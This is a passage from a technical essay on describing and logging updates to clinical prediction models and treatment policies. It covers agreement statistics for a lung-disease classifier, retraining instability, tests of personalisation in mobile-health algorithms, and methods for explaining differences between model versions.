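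The agreement figure slightly overstates how often the new model agrees with the old one. Because 29 patients had no breathing measurement, version 2 passed their cases to version 1, and the outputs had to match. Among the 271 patients the new model assessed itself, the two versions agreed on 261, or 96.3%.

Version 2's two new errors could both be missed cases of IPF, both be false alarms, or be one of each, and its sensitivity, specificity and agreement would be the same. If both were missed cases, version 2 also found five cases that version 1 had missed, for the same net gain of three. If both were false alarms, it found three new cases and lost none, and it corrected five of version 1's errors among the patients without IPF. If there was one of each, it corrected four errors and made one new one among the patients with IPF, and did the same among those without it. The difference matters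 to patients because a missed case may delay the drugs that slow the disease, while a false alarm may lead to treatment for a disease the patient doesn't have.

A reader can work out more from the confidence intervals, which the researchers calculated by repeatedly drawing new samples from the 300 patients and recomputing the difference between the versions. For sensitivity, the interval ran from −1.2 to +9.1 percentage points. If there had been no new errors among patients with IPF, none of the samples could have shown a fall, and the interval could not have extended below zero. By the same reasoning, the interval for specificity, −0.5 to +3.7, means there was at least one new false alarm. There were only two new errors, so one was a missed case of IPF and the other was a false alarm. Clinicians should not have to work this out, and it still doesn't identify the two patients. The researchers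 have not published the outputs for individual patients, although they offer them on request.

The same arithmetic works for the subgroups in the paper, and it gives a less comfortable picture than the overall score.

| Patients | Number | Outputs changed | To right | To wrong | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 220/222 (99.1%) |
| Thin-slice diagnostic scans | 137 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 100/102 (98.0%) |
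| Thin-slice scans, diagnosis unclear without biopsy | 124 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 94/96 (97.9%) |
| All other scans | 163 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 120/120 (100%) |

Fibresolve is meant for thin-slice scans, and doctors most need help with patients whose diagnosis is unclear. Both new errors were in that group. Two patients are far too few to conclude that the update is worse there, but a log that gave only the overall score would not show where the errors occurred.

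The gain in specificity also looks weaker because the entire net gain comes from patients for whom "not IPF" is the least certain answer. The 217 patients without IPF include 54 whose lung disease the doctors could not classify. Without those 54, both versions have a specificity of 90.2%.

McNemar's test uses only the cases that changed, and checks whether more of them changed in one direction than chance would explain. The researchers report a p-value of 1.00, which indicates no such imbalance, but a split of eight to two would give about 0.11. The test seems to have compared how often each version gave a positive verdict, not how often it was right. Each version gave a positive verdict to 63 patients, with five patients gaining one and five losing one after the update, which fits the published value. Neither p-value would establish an improvement.

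The other is the non-inferiority test in the device's predetermined change control plan. Version 2 passed if the data ruled out a loss of more than ten percentage points in sensitivity or specificity. It passed easily, but the margin is wide. If version 2 had found three fewer cases of IPF instead of three more, the interval for sensitivity would have been roughly the mirror image, −9.1 to +1.2, and the update would still have passed this test, though it might have failed the plan's separate requirement of a sensitivity above 30%. "Non-inferior" in a log entry means only that the version is not worse by more than the margin, so the entry should state the margin.

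### How much changes through retraining alone

It is easy to read too much into a count of changed outputs, even a correct one. Suppose a maker adds a year of new patients, retrains the model, and finds that 3% of the outputs have changed. This does not by itself show that the model learned something from the new patients. Some outputs might well have changed if the maker had retrained it on the old data, because even the order of the training examples matters.

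In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of instability in models for young people with type 1 diabetes. They used four datasets with 496 participants under 20 who wore continuous glucose monitors. The model predicted whether a participant would have a high-risk week, defined as one with more than three episodes of glucose above 250 mg/dL, each lasting at least three hours. The researchers divided each dataset into six batches by date and retrained the model as the batches came in.

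Between 0% and 7% of predictions flipped from one retraining to the next. The researchers called a participant unstable if more than 20% of their predictions flipped across the retrainings. Of participants from lower-income households, 5.4% were unstable, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income households. Among older children, 4.2% were unstable, compared with 1.3% of younger children. Overall accuracy figures did not always reveal these differences, though the differences are small and no dataset had more than 181 people.

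The researchers tested how much a prediction depended on the particular training sample. They redrew the training data at random many times, trained a model on each draw, and checked how often the models agreed about the same person. They called a person's predictions unstable if this agreement fell below 0.75 at any stage, meaning more than a one-in-four chance that two equally legitimate models would disagree. They give inconsistent figures for how common this was, with an average of 31.9% of individuals in the text but between 9% and 17% in a table of subgroups.

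The researchers also compared models that performed almost equally well on the same task, and found that pairs of them disagreed on roughly 20% to 32% of predictions. A maker choosing between two such models would see little difference in accuracy, but the choice would change the advice in a fifth or more of cases. The models were weak, with an average AUC of about 0.65 at best, so many predictions were probably close to the cut-off, where a small shift can change the answer. Predictions from a more accurate model would probably change less often. Avoiding retraining was not a solution either, because models the researchers never retrained were less accurate on average than those they retrained on all past data.

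A maker can measure how much its model varies between training runs by training a control with the old data and method, changing only the random seed. It then runs the original and the control on the reference set and counts the cases where their outputs differ. If the control differs from the original on nine of 300 cases and the updated model differs from the original on ten, the maker has little reason to attribute the changes to the new data. If the control differs on only one, the new data or method probably made a difference.

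It's better to train several controls, because a single one may be unusual. Suppose the maker trains 20 models by the old recipe and 20 by the new one. One patient gets a positive result from one of the old models and 19 of the new ones, so the update has systematically changed the result for patients like this one. Another gets a positive result from nine of the old models and 11 of the new ones. This patient's result was never stable, which would have been useful for the doctor to know even before the update. Finding out which part of the update caused a systematic change takes separate experiments.

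Retraining a neural network with a new seed usually changes the starting parameters and the order of the examples, and so the finished model. Logistic regression, the simpler method that Bilionis and colleagues used, normally reaches the same solution from any starting point, so the maker has to redraw the training data instead, as they did. For Fibresolve, the natural control would be to retrain the new part of version 2 with other seeds and see whether the same ten patients' results change. The paper reports no such control.

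Unstable cases still belong in the log, because even when a patient's result changed only by chance, their doctor will want to know.

### Testing whether an online learner has learned anything

Online learning systems have another problem, because their random choices become their training data. If an app happens to suggest a walk on several days when the user was going to walk anyway, its estimate of the benefit goes up and it sends more suggestions. After a month, it may appear to have learned that this user responds well.

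In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) devised a test of whether an algorithm had really personalised its decisions. They applied it to HeartSteps, a trial with 91 users who had mildly raised blood pressure. The algorithm decided five times a day whether to send each user an activity suggestion, and learned separately for each user. For some users, it predicted almost throughout the trial that suggestions would help, which looked like successful personalisation.

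The researchers first measured apparent personalisation by calculating, for each user, the share of the time that the forecast benefit was above zero. If suggestions make no difference to a user, this score should tend to be around 0.5. The researchers called a user "interesting" if the score was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

Then they built a simulated version of each user from that user's own data, but set the effect of a suggestion to zero. They kept the user's real circumstances, such as location, and the unexplained ups and downs in their step counts. They ran the same learning algorithm on each simulated user 500 times, with new random choices each time. Since there was no effect to learn, any pattern that appeared in these runs was due to chance. They then counted how often the simulated trials produced as many interesting users as the real trial.

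Of the 63 users with enough data, 18 were interesting. About 20% of the simulated trials had at least as many, so on this count alone, the apparent personalisation could easily have been due to chance.

The researchers then counted high and low scores separately. In the real trial, 17 users had a score of at least 0.9, more than in any of the 500 simulations, and only one had a score of 0.1 or less, fewer than in any of them. The total was unremarkable, but the unusual split between high and low scores suggests that the algorithm did learn that suggestions help many users. When the researchers tested the 18 users individually, the scores of 13 were very unlikely to be due to chance, but those of the other five could have been.

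They used the same method to test whether the algorithm had learned to treat a user differently in different circumstances. It appeared to have done so for 39 of 60 users based on how variable their recent activity was, and for seven of 12 based on whether they were at home or work. Both counts were higher than in any simulation. It appeared to have done so based on engagement with the app for four of 43 users, which was fewer than in the simulations. The designers had expected engagement to be useful, so they now have a reason to define it differently or drop it.

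Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. It assumes that the simple model of how users respond is correct and that their responses don't change over time. It is also exploratory, so it is better for casting doubt on a claim than for proving one. Because the step counts had been overwritten, the researchers also had to run their simulations on the corrected data rather than on the estimates the algorithm had sometimes used.

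Trella and colleagues later applied the test to Oralytics. The algorithm had learned that an evening prompt helps participants who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before, and the simulations suggested that this was real. They also supported its finding that morning prompts don't help participants who already brush well, have had more prompts and have recently opened the app. But for participants who brushed poorly, had received more prompts and had not opened the app, the forecast benefit of a morning prompt rose during the trial much as it did in simulations where prompts had no effect. A log entry could correctly state that the estimated benefit had risen for these participants, but there would not be enough evidence to state that the system had learned that morning prompts work for them.

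## Describing changes in risk scores and diagnoses

Nobody can review 2,000 changed sepsis scores one by one, as a doctor could with ten changed lung scan results. The maker has to find what the changed cases have in common and describe it clearly, a kind of comparison researchers call *model diffing*. For a model that returns a score or a label, the maker can show which inputs gained or lost influence, write rules that identify the patients on whom the versions disagree, or have a language model describe the difference. Treatment policies need other methods because their advice also affects the patient's later condition.

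### Subtracting one explanation from another

A *feature attribution* is a number for how much one input contributed to one patient's score. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, calculate attributions for both versions and subtract the old from the new. To get each attribution, they set one input to its average value and measure how far the score falls:

φⱼ(x) = f(x) − f(x with input j set to its average)

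Δφⱼ(x) = φⱼ(x) in the new version − φⱼ(x) in the old version

Here x is the patient and f is the score for whichever diagnosis the new version gives.

Suppose a sepsis model uses only heart rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. The score is in log-odds, a scale on which zero means a 50% chance. The old version computes −2 + 0.5 × lactate + 0.8 × heart rate, with both inputs in standard deviations above the average. Retraining doubles the multiplier for lactate to 1.0 and changes nothing else. For a patient whose lactate is two standard deviations above average and whose heart rate is one above, the result is:

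| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Lactate attribution | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Heart rate attribution | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Score | −0.2 | 0.8 | +1.0 |
| Chance of sepsis | 45% | 69% | +24 points |

The log entry could read: "A high lactate now raises the sepsis score twice as much as before. Heart rate counts the same."

Even in a model this small, the differences in attributions may not add up to the change in score. If retraining had also raised the starting value from −2 to −1.5, every patient's score would rise by another 0.5, but no attribution would change, because the starting value cancels out. Inputs that interact can also cause a mismatch. Suppose the new version computes −2 + 1.4 × lactate × heart rate. The patient's score is still 0.8, but setting either input to its average removes the whole product, so the method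 attributes 2.8 to each. The attribution differences now add up to 3.8, although the score rose by only 1.0.

Hemmat and Fatemi have a check that catches both problems. Their *Delta Conservation Error* is the average gap between the summed attribution differences and the actual change in score:

DCE = average of |Σⱼ Δφⱼ(x) − Δf(x)|

This measure is zero for the patient in the table, 0.5 with the higher starting value, and 2.8 when the inputs multiply. A second measure, the coupling score, is the correlation between the total size of the attribution differences and the size of the score change. Hemmat and Fatemi also check whether the ten most influential inputs are still the same, how much influence has shifted between inputs, and whether the results stay similar when they add a little noise to the data.

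The method was tested on 45 updates, using five types of model and three standard datasets. The only medical dataset has 569 breast cancer cases with 30 measurements each. The updates changed settings, such as how deep a decision tree may grow, and none involved retraining on new patients. For five of the updates, the conservation error was zero and the top ten inputs stayed the same. These updates, such as a different way of searching for the same neighbouring cases, should not change the predictions, so the result mainly shows that the method doesn't report differences where there are none.

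The results for larger updates are less reassuring. For logistic regression, the attribution differences had an average total size of 4.2 and a conservation error of 0.5. For random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, the figures were 36.2 and 29.6. When the researchers limited the depth of the trees in the breast cancer forest, the coupling score was 0.94 but the conservation error was 62. The attributions changed most for the patients whose scores changed most, but their sum was far from the actual change in score. A high coupling score therefore doesn't mean that the method identified the right inputs.

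Hemmat and Fatemi suggest that an update with a coupling score above 0.6 can proceed after a short human review if accuracy has improved. A maker should check the conservation error before relying on that rule. If the error is high, Hemmat and Fatemi advise switching to an attribution method whose results do add up. Whether post hoc explanations can be trusted at all is a wider question, but an explanation that fails this check should not go into a log.

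### When inputs overlap

Attribution differences can also mislead when two inputs carry some of the same information. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) used records of 78,475 emergency visits to study the effect of adding laboratory results to a model that predicts hospital admission. The weight on age changed the most of any original input, falling from 0.55 to 0.41. At a second hospital it fell from 0.60 to 0.44.

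The researchers suggest that age now counts for less because older patients more often had laboratory results, so the model probably gets from the results part of what it used to get from age. This is more likely than old age having turned out to be less of a risk, which a clinician might conclude from reading "age now counts for less". For a patient who has had blood tests, the changes to age and laboratory results may largely cancel out. For a patient without them, the model loses part of the information it got from age and has no results to replace it. About 17% of visits had no results at the three-hour mark, when the model made its prediction, and an average over all patients would hide the effect on this group.

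A maker can check for this problem by retraining the model several times. If influence shifts between two inputs from run to run while the scores stay much the same, the maker should report the two as a group in the log. The maker can calculate the group's attribution by setting both inputs to their averages at the same time. This also avoids some of the impossible combinations of patient data that the method creates when it changes one input but not a closely related one.

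### Writing rules for the patients on whom the versions disagree

Attributions describe the model, but a clinician may just want to know which patients to watch. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for this called DeltaXplainer. It pools the training data of both model versions, runs every case through each version, and labels the case "agree" or "disagree". It then trains a decision tree to predict the label and turns every branch that ends in "disagree" into a rule. For a sepsis model, a rule might be "lactate above 4 and age under 40".

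*Coverage*, *precision* and *recall* measure how good the rules are. Suppose the versions disagree on 50 of 1,000 patients. A rule applies to 40 patients, and the versions disagree on 30 of those. Its coverage is 4% (40 of 1,000), its precision is 75% (30 of 40), and its recall is 60% (30 of 50). Accuracy is not useful here, since a tree that never predicted a disagreement would be right for 95% of patients.

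Rida and colleagues tested the tool by altering part of a dataset, retraining a random forest on the altered data, and comparing the retrained forest with the original. The table gives their averages for electricity price data when they required each rule to cover at least 1% of cases.

| Alteration | Number of rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift in some inputs | 7.5 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
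| Shuffled values | 30.3 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Slight noise | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

The rules work well when the changed cases lie close together, as they do after an abrupt shift. After a subtle change, the rules miss three-quarters of the disagreements, and about half of the cases they flag are false alarms. When the researchers raised the minimum coverage to 10%, the tool found no rules for the noisy data, and a maker could easily mistake an empty list for proof that nothing changed.

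This method suits small updates poorly because, as *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (2021) points out, the versions may disagree on too few cases to characterise meaningfully. The paper instead proposes finding what would have to be different about a case to change each version's output, and comparing the results. When the output changes for only ten patients, as in the Fibresolve update, it would be simpler to list them.

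Someone also needs to check that the rules make medical sense. In a test on simulated loan applications, DeltaXplainer produced a rule for people older than 109.62 because the researchers had shifted the ages to imitate drift. The tree is also trained only on whether the two versions give different results, so its rules don't show whether the new version raises or lowers a patient's risk score. Fitting one tree to the patients who gained an alert and another to those who lost one would solve this.

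*Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) uses a different tree that does show the direction. This single tree approximates both models, which share its upper branches and have separate branches only where they differ. In an example comparing a logistic regression with a random forest on breast cancer data, the branches separate when one measurement is 116.05 or more. The forest's branch then puts every case in one class, while the regression's branch uses the other class if that measurement is below 118.85 and a second one is below 0.1. Someone who knows roughly how the old model works can use the tree to see where the new one differs.

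### Rules that stop holding after retraining

Some users have learned a rule from the old version and want to know if it still applies. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that can answer this. It stores the paths through a decision tree as sets of inequalities, so a user can ask which conditions lead to a given output in both versions or in only one.

In one demonstration, researchers split a dataset on adults' incomes in half and trained a small decision tree on each half, as if the second were a retrained version of the first. For one person whom both trees put in the lower income group, a capital gain above 5,095.5 would have changed the first tree's answer, but changing the second tree's answer would have taken a gain above 5,119.0. Anyone who relied on the old rule and had a gain between the two figures would now get a different answer. A medical log could use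 the same format: "Lowering average glucose to just under 9.0 used to move this patient out of the high-risk group. The limit is now 8.8."

ReasonX's answer is exact if the model is itself a decision tree. For a more complex model, ReasonX needs a tree that imitates it, and that tree may be too rough. One such tree in the paper disagreed with the original model on 7.9% of cases, while Fibresolve's update changed only 3.3% of outputs. A maker comparing two trees that rough could not tell a real change of that size from an error in the trees. DeltaXplainer avoids this particular problem because it takes the disagreements from the real models.

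ReasonX can estimate how often one of its rules matches the complex model by testing the rule on 10,000 artificial cases. It draws these cases evenly from the range the rule allows and ignores correlations between inputs, so some may describe patients who could not exist. A maker should therefore repeat the check on real records. Neither ReasonX's retraining demonstration nor the tests of DeltaXplainer used medical data.

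### Small groups that the rules leave out

Siddappa and colleagues found a clinically important change that a short list of rules could easily omit. They used each model to list the 20% of emergency visits with the highest risk of admission. The list from the model that used laboratory results included 38.4% of all patients who were later admitted, compared with 35.9% for a model retrained on the old inputs. But among admitted patients who had no results yet, it included only 4.2%, compared with 18.8%. The second hospital showed the same pattern, with 4.9% compared with 22.6% for patients without results.

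In a test set of about 23,600 visits, the new model flagged about 38 of these untested patients and the ordinary retrained model flagged about 167. The difference, roughly 130 patients, is about half a percent of all visits. If each rule must cover at least 1% of cases, the tree can describe these patients only as part of a larger group. Its rules also can't identify them as untested unless the maker adds an input showing whether test results were available.

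Low recall is the warning sign, because it means many disagreements fall outside every rule. The maker should review those cases and also report results for groups chosen in advance, such as patients who lack a particular test. These checks can lead directly to a fix. When Siddappa and colleagues set separate alert thresholds for tested and untested patients, the list caught 18.7% of the untested patients who were admitted and still caught 38.1% of all admitted patients.

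### Having a language model write the description

Rules full of decimals are hard to read, so a maker may want plain sentences. *VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) gives a language model a table of cases with the outputs of two predictive models and asks it to describe where the two models differ. It tests the description by giving it to a second language model, along with new cases and one predictive model's outputs, and asking that language model to predict the other predictive model's outputs. An informative description should let the second language model predict the disagreements.

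The datasets cover blood donors, cars and 768 people tested for diabetes. For the main tests, the researchers made pairs of models by adding random noise to a trained model's parameters, and kept pairs with similar accuracy. The table shows the results for logistic regression on the diabetes data, where the paired models disagreed on 20% to 25% of cases. The last row shows the calculated score for a reader that ignores the description and copies the outputs it was given.

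| Author of the description | Correct overall | Correct where the models disagree | Correct where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 58% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 57% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 61% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 | 71% | 55% | 78% |
| None (copying) | 75–80% | 0% | 100% |

Copying does about as well on the overall scores, so the other columns are more informative. With Claude's descriptions, the reader expected a disagreement in 57% of the cases where there was one and in 11% of the cases where there was none. In the terms used for rules, that is a recall of 57% and a precision of roughly 60%. A description this good could direct a clinician's attention, but it would miss over two-fifths of the patients whose predictions changed.

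Scores improved when the prompt also showed how the predictive models worked. Overall accuracy reached about 90% for pairs of decision trees on the blood donor data when the prompt included the trees' branches. In another test, Doda and colleagues retrained models on altered donor data, which is closer to a real update. Using Claude's descriptions, the reader predicted 88% of the disagreements between logistic regressions. All four language models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

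A description can be well written and still be wrong. Claude and GPT-4o described the same pair of blood donor models, but for overlapping ranges of the inputs they disagreed about which model predicts a donation. At least one description must be wrong for those inputs, though both read equally well. Gemini referred to donors whose last donation was less than "−70 months" ago, because the researchers had rescaled the data and the value was no longer in months.

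Errors like these are easy to find if the description gives definite ranges. The maker can select the patients who fit each statement, run their data through both versions, and count how many outputs changed in the stated direction. A phrase like "the new model is somewhat more cautious in complex cases" can't be checked this way, so it should not go into the log. Having the language model reword rules that the maker has already checked would be safer than having it find the differences itself. The maker would still need to test the reworded rules with clinicians, since the only readers in this study were language models.

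### Models that read scans

These methods depend on named inputs, such as lactate or age. A scan consists of pixels, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing to a radiologist. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) presents a method that compares how two image models represent the same pictures internally and displays the differences as images. In tests on models with known differences, the method recovered distinctions that existing explanation tools missed. The tests used general photographs and pictures of wildlife, so the method's value for medical scans is unknown. For now, the maker of a scan-reading model can show radiologists the scans whose readings changed, sorted by diagnosis and scanner type.

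## Describing changes in a treatment policy

Treatment policies are harder to compare than risk scores because an early difference in advice changes the states that patients reach later. Suppose the April version of the vasopressin policy starts the drug at hour four and the March version waits. By hour five, the patient treated under the April version may have a higher blood pressure and need less norepinephrine. The two versions may then give different advice, even if both would give the same advice for a patient in either state.

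Small differences between two versions of a treatment policy can affect many patients. If the versions choose differently in 5% of states and each patient goes through 12 decisions, 46% of patients would have at least one decision where the versions differ (1 − 0.95¹²), assuming the differences are independent. Differences usually cluster in similar patients, so the real share would be lower, but it could still be well above 5%.

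A reference case set also becomes less complete. Its cases come from patients whom doctors or the old version treated, so it may contain few of the states that patients would reach under the new version. Frost, Watkins and colleagues studied a similar problem with software agents that move through a grid of rooms in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2021). Recordings of an agent that always started in one room gave viewers little idea of what it would do from another. They steered the agent to a wider range of reachable positions and recorded what it did from there. The new recordings helped people on one of two prediction tasks.

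Averages can also hide these differences. Intensive care papers often use heat maps of doses to compare a policy with doctors' practice. *medDreamer* (2025), for example, shows how often a sepsis policy and clinicians choose each combination of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), with separate maps for different levels of organ failure. Such a map would reveal a general move towards higher doses, but it would not change if an update moved a high dose from one patient to another who was equally ill.

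*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) compares two learned policies that both agreed closely with doctors' doses on average. One tended to prescribe less. Patients whose care was closer to that policy had lower mortality, while those whose care was closer to the other had higher mortality. A change log that recorded only average agreement would have made the two policies look alike. The mortality results don't prove that the first policy was safer, because the patients may have differed in other ways.

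### Finding the states where two policies diverge

Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, set out a procedure that starts with two policies and ends with a readable sentence. They first look for *diverging states*, in which the policies choose differently and the choice affects what happens next. Call the old policy π_b and the new one π_e. In state s, their most probable actions are a_b and a_e, and the most probable next states are s′_b and s′_e. A diverging state meets both of these conditions:

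1. a_b ≠ a_e, or |π_b(a_b|s) − π_e(a_e|s)| > κ_π
2. s′_b ≠ s′_e, or |T(s′_b|s, π_b) − T(s′_e|s, π_e)| > κ_T

A state is diverging if the two policies differ there in both their actions and the results. The actions differ if the policies prefer different ones, or prefer the same one with clearly different probabilities. The same test applies to the results, using T, the probability of moving to a given next state. The maker chooses the thresholds for these tests, κ_π for actions and κ_T for results. In a toy problem with 11 states, the policies choose different actions in three. In one of the three, both actions lead to the same place, so only the other two are diverging states.

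The second condition removes trivial differences, but it covers only one step. Extra fluid may make no visible difference over the next four hours but still contribute to fluid overload two days later. The maker can reduce this problem by including the running total of fluid in the patient's state, as Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) do in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. T is also an estimate for real patients. It would be safer to keep a count of all changed actions in the log and use the second condition to decide which to describe first.

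Checking every possible state is impractical when the state includes 20 continuous measurements, so Yao and colleagues simulate courses of treatment. They follow one policy until it reaches a diverging state, then continue separately under each policy and look for further diverging states on both branches. This finds states that patients reach only because the policies differed earlier. Computation grows exponentially with the number of splits, so the user sets a limit. In the researchers' experience, a small limit often yields enough diverging states.

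Without a simulator, the method checks every state in the existing records instead. This version can't find states that would arise only under the new policy, which are part of what makes treatment policies hard to compare.

### From diverging states to a sentence

There may be many diverging states, so Yao and colleagues group them into regions. They label each diverging state with its old and new actions, such as "fluids before, vasopressor now", and label every other state zero. They then train a rule-based classifier to predict the labels. Its rules describe the regions in terms of the patient's measurements. Unlike DeltaXplainer's rules, which only mark disagreement, these rules also give the direction of the change.

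The people who will read the explanation next choose which outcomes to compare, and these can differ from the outcomes in the policy's reward. For example, a doctor may train a policy to correct low blood pressure but also want to know how it affects breathing. For each outcome, the researchers estimate the expected result under both policies, with a confidence interval for the new one. If higher is better, they call the new policy better when its whole interval lies above the old policy's estimate, and worse when it lies entirely below. Otherwise they call the difference "unknown".

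Finally, they follow the new policy from many starting states and record which diverging regions it passes through, in order. A second classifier groups starting states that lead to the same sequence and the same outcomes. Each group gets a sentence that names the starting state, lists what the new policy does instead of the old one in each region, and gives the expected differences in outcome. For a policy that controls fluids and vasopressors, an invented example might read:

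"For patients who arrive with low blood pressure and high lactate, the new version gives a vasopressor instead of more fluid after the first two litres. It also stops fluids once blood pressure recovers, whereas the old version continued them. Fluid overload has improved, but the effect on deaths is unknown."

The sequence matters because the second change may apply only to patients already treated under the first. A plain list of rules would show both changes but not how they are connected.

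The researchers demonstrated the method on the toy problem and on an agent that crosses a flat map to reach a goal. In the second task, the new policy made three changes to the route. The explanation was correct that the agent would collect more reward but spend less time in the area where the user wanted it to stay. The researchers used no patient data and did not test whether people understand the sentences. On hospital data, the regions would be less neatly defined, and many more outcomes would probably be unknown.

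### Training the new policy to need a shorter explanation

If a retrained policy differs from the old one in hundreds of ways, even a good method will produce a long explanation. Yao and colleagues' second idea is to limit the changes during training. They look for the policy π that achieves the

maximum of E_π[Σ R(s_t, a_t)], subject to E_π[Σ C(s_t, a_t)] ≤ κ

R is the reward. C is 1 when the new policy's action differs from the old policy's most probable action, and 0 otherwise. The constraint therefore caps the expected number of changed actions in a course of treatment at κ. At κ = 0, the new policy must always take the old policy's most probable action. If κ is large enough, the constraint has no effect.

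Limiting the changes can lower the expected reward. Suppose three changes would each affect every patient once and add 5, 2 and 0.5 to the expected reward. With κ = 1, the best choice is to make only the first change, which gives up 2.5 of the available 7.5, or a third of the improvement. In the researchers' tests, expected reward generally rose as they allowed more changes. In the map task, the policy at κ = 2 collected less reward than the best policy but stayed longer in the area the user preferred, so someone who cared about both might choose it.

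The constraint doesn't directly limit the length of the explanation. A hundred different changes that each affect one patient in a hundred use the same budget as one change that affects everybody, but take far longer to describe. Conversely, a single rule that applies at every decision for a week uses the budget many times over. A maker that wants a short log entry should also limit the number of regions.

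Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie (2022), in *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems*, limit changes to the weights in the policy instead of the actions. They point out that Yao and colleagues' method can list where two policies act differently while leaving the difference in their parameters a black box. Their own policy is a simple formula that gives each measurement a weight. They maximise

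V(β) − λ‖β − b‖₁

where V is the expected reward, β holds the new weights, b holds the weights that best describe current practice, and the last term is the sum of the absolute differences between them. A larger λ pulls more weights back to their existing values. For an update, the maker could use the old version's weights as b.

They tried this on records of about 4,700 intensive care patients with low blood pressure. The decision was whether to give a vasopressor over the next 15 minutes, and the reward was blood pressure at the end of that period. As λ increased, the weight on platelet count quickly returned to its existing value, with almost no loss of reward, while the weight on blood pressure stayed changed the longest. The resulting short explanation is that the new policy weighs blood pressure differently and treats the other eight measurements much as before. It's less clear that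 patients would benefit, since vasopressors are designed to raise blood pressure and the reward measures only that.

The simulations also show that a short explanation can omit a measurement that matters. Two of the nine simulated measurements affected the result, but the researchers asked for a policy that changed about one weight. Across 500 datasets, the method changed the weight on the more important measurement 97% of the time and the weight on the other 27% of the time. It changed the weight on each of the seven irrelevant measurements 10% to 12% of the time. The maker should therefore repeat the training before reporting which weight changed.

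*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) allows a change only where there is enough evidence. Its method recommends an action if doctors have taken it at least a set number of times in similar states and the results look at least as good as those of usual practice. Otherwise it defers to the doctor. With the minimum set at 50, it deferred more than 95% of the time on intensive care records of patients with low blood pressure. Doctors could review the remaining recommendations much faster than those of a policy that recommends an action in every state.

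A readable rule can rest on very little data. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) groups intensive care decisions into 33 clusters, few enough for a doctor to read through. The largest contains 117,730 decision points and the smallest contains 13. A log should give the number of decision points behind each rule next to it, or readers will assume that all the rules have similar support.

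### Showing people the most important disagreements

Some readers may find it easier to watch two policies handle the same case than to read a rule. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) describes a way to make short videos of the moments when two agents disagree. One agent, the leader, controls the simulation, and at every step the software also checks what the other agent would do. When their choices differ, the software lets the other agent take over for a few steps, records the result, and then returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the leader. It then repeats the process with the roles reversed, because each agent reaches situations that the other may never meet.

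This can produce far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the researchers rank them by how far apart the two agents end up. Each agent has its own estimate, Q, of the future reward from an action in a given state. The agents may use different scales, so the researchers first convert each one's estimates to a range from 0 to 1:

Q′ = (Q − min Q) / (max Q − min Q)

An agent's value for a state is its highest Q′ in that state, and V(s) is the sum of the two agents' values for s. If the leader ends in state s_L and the other agent in s_D, the importance of the disagreement is |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|.

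Suppose two treatment policies disagree about a patient, and the researchers follow each policy for six hours. The old and new policies value the first end state at 0.8 and 0.9, for a total of 1.7, and the second at 0.5 and 0.4, for a total of 0.9. The disagreement's score is the difference between the totals, 0.8. Another disagreement has totals of 1.5 and 1.4 and scores only 0.1, perhaps because the patient reaches much the same condition under either policy. The summary includes the disagreement that scored 0.8.

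The ranking depends on the rewards the policies were trained to maximize. If neither version's reward counts kidney injury, a disagreement that affects only the kidneys will score close to zero. The maker of a medical policy should therefore also rank disagreements by a list of harms selected by clinicians, including harms the reward leaves out.

In the first user study, 74 people watched agents play Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, and tried to identify the better player. One group saw the disagreement videos, while the other saw separate highlights of each agent, taken from moments when its decisions mattered most. The disagreement group did significantly better on all three pairs of agents. Some people in the highlights group thought the best player was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs.

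The second study's results were more mixed. Its 45 participants watched simulated cars on a highway and tried to tell which driver cared more about, for example, speed or distance from other cars. The disagreement videos worked significantly better for one pair of drivers, but mainly because the highlights of one driver happened to show it only in the bottom lane. For another pair, they worked worse on one question, though the difference was not statistically significant. The type of video did not significantly affect people's confidence or satisfaction in either study, so a maker can't judge a summary by asking readers how sure they feel.

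For a hospital, the equivalent would be two simulated charts that start from the same patient. The charts would be only as good as the simulator, and no patient simulator is as reliable as the rules of Frogger. Few researchers have worked on comparing policies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists only two works on the topic, one of them by Amitai and Amir. More recently, *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) tests side-by-side demonstrations on people who must judge whether an update helped.

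*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) replaces the videos with text summaries of a policy's behaviour, written by a language model. People preferred these summaries to demonstrations, and they identified the agent at least as well from the summaries as from demonstrations. However, each summary describes a single policy. Two summaries may differ only because the language model mentioned different things, so the maker still has to check each apparent change by running both versions.

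### Comparing expected consequences

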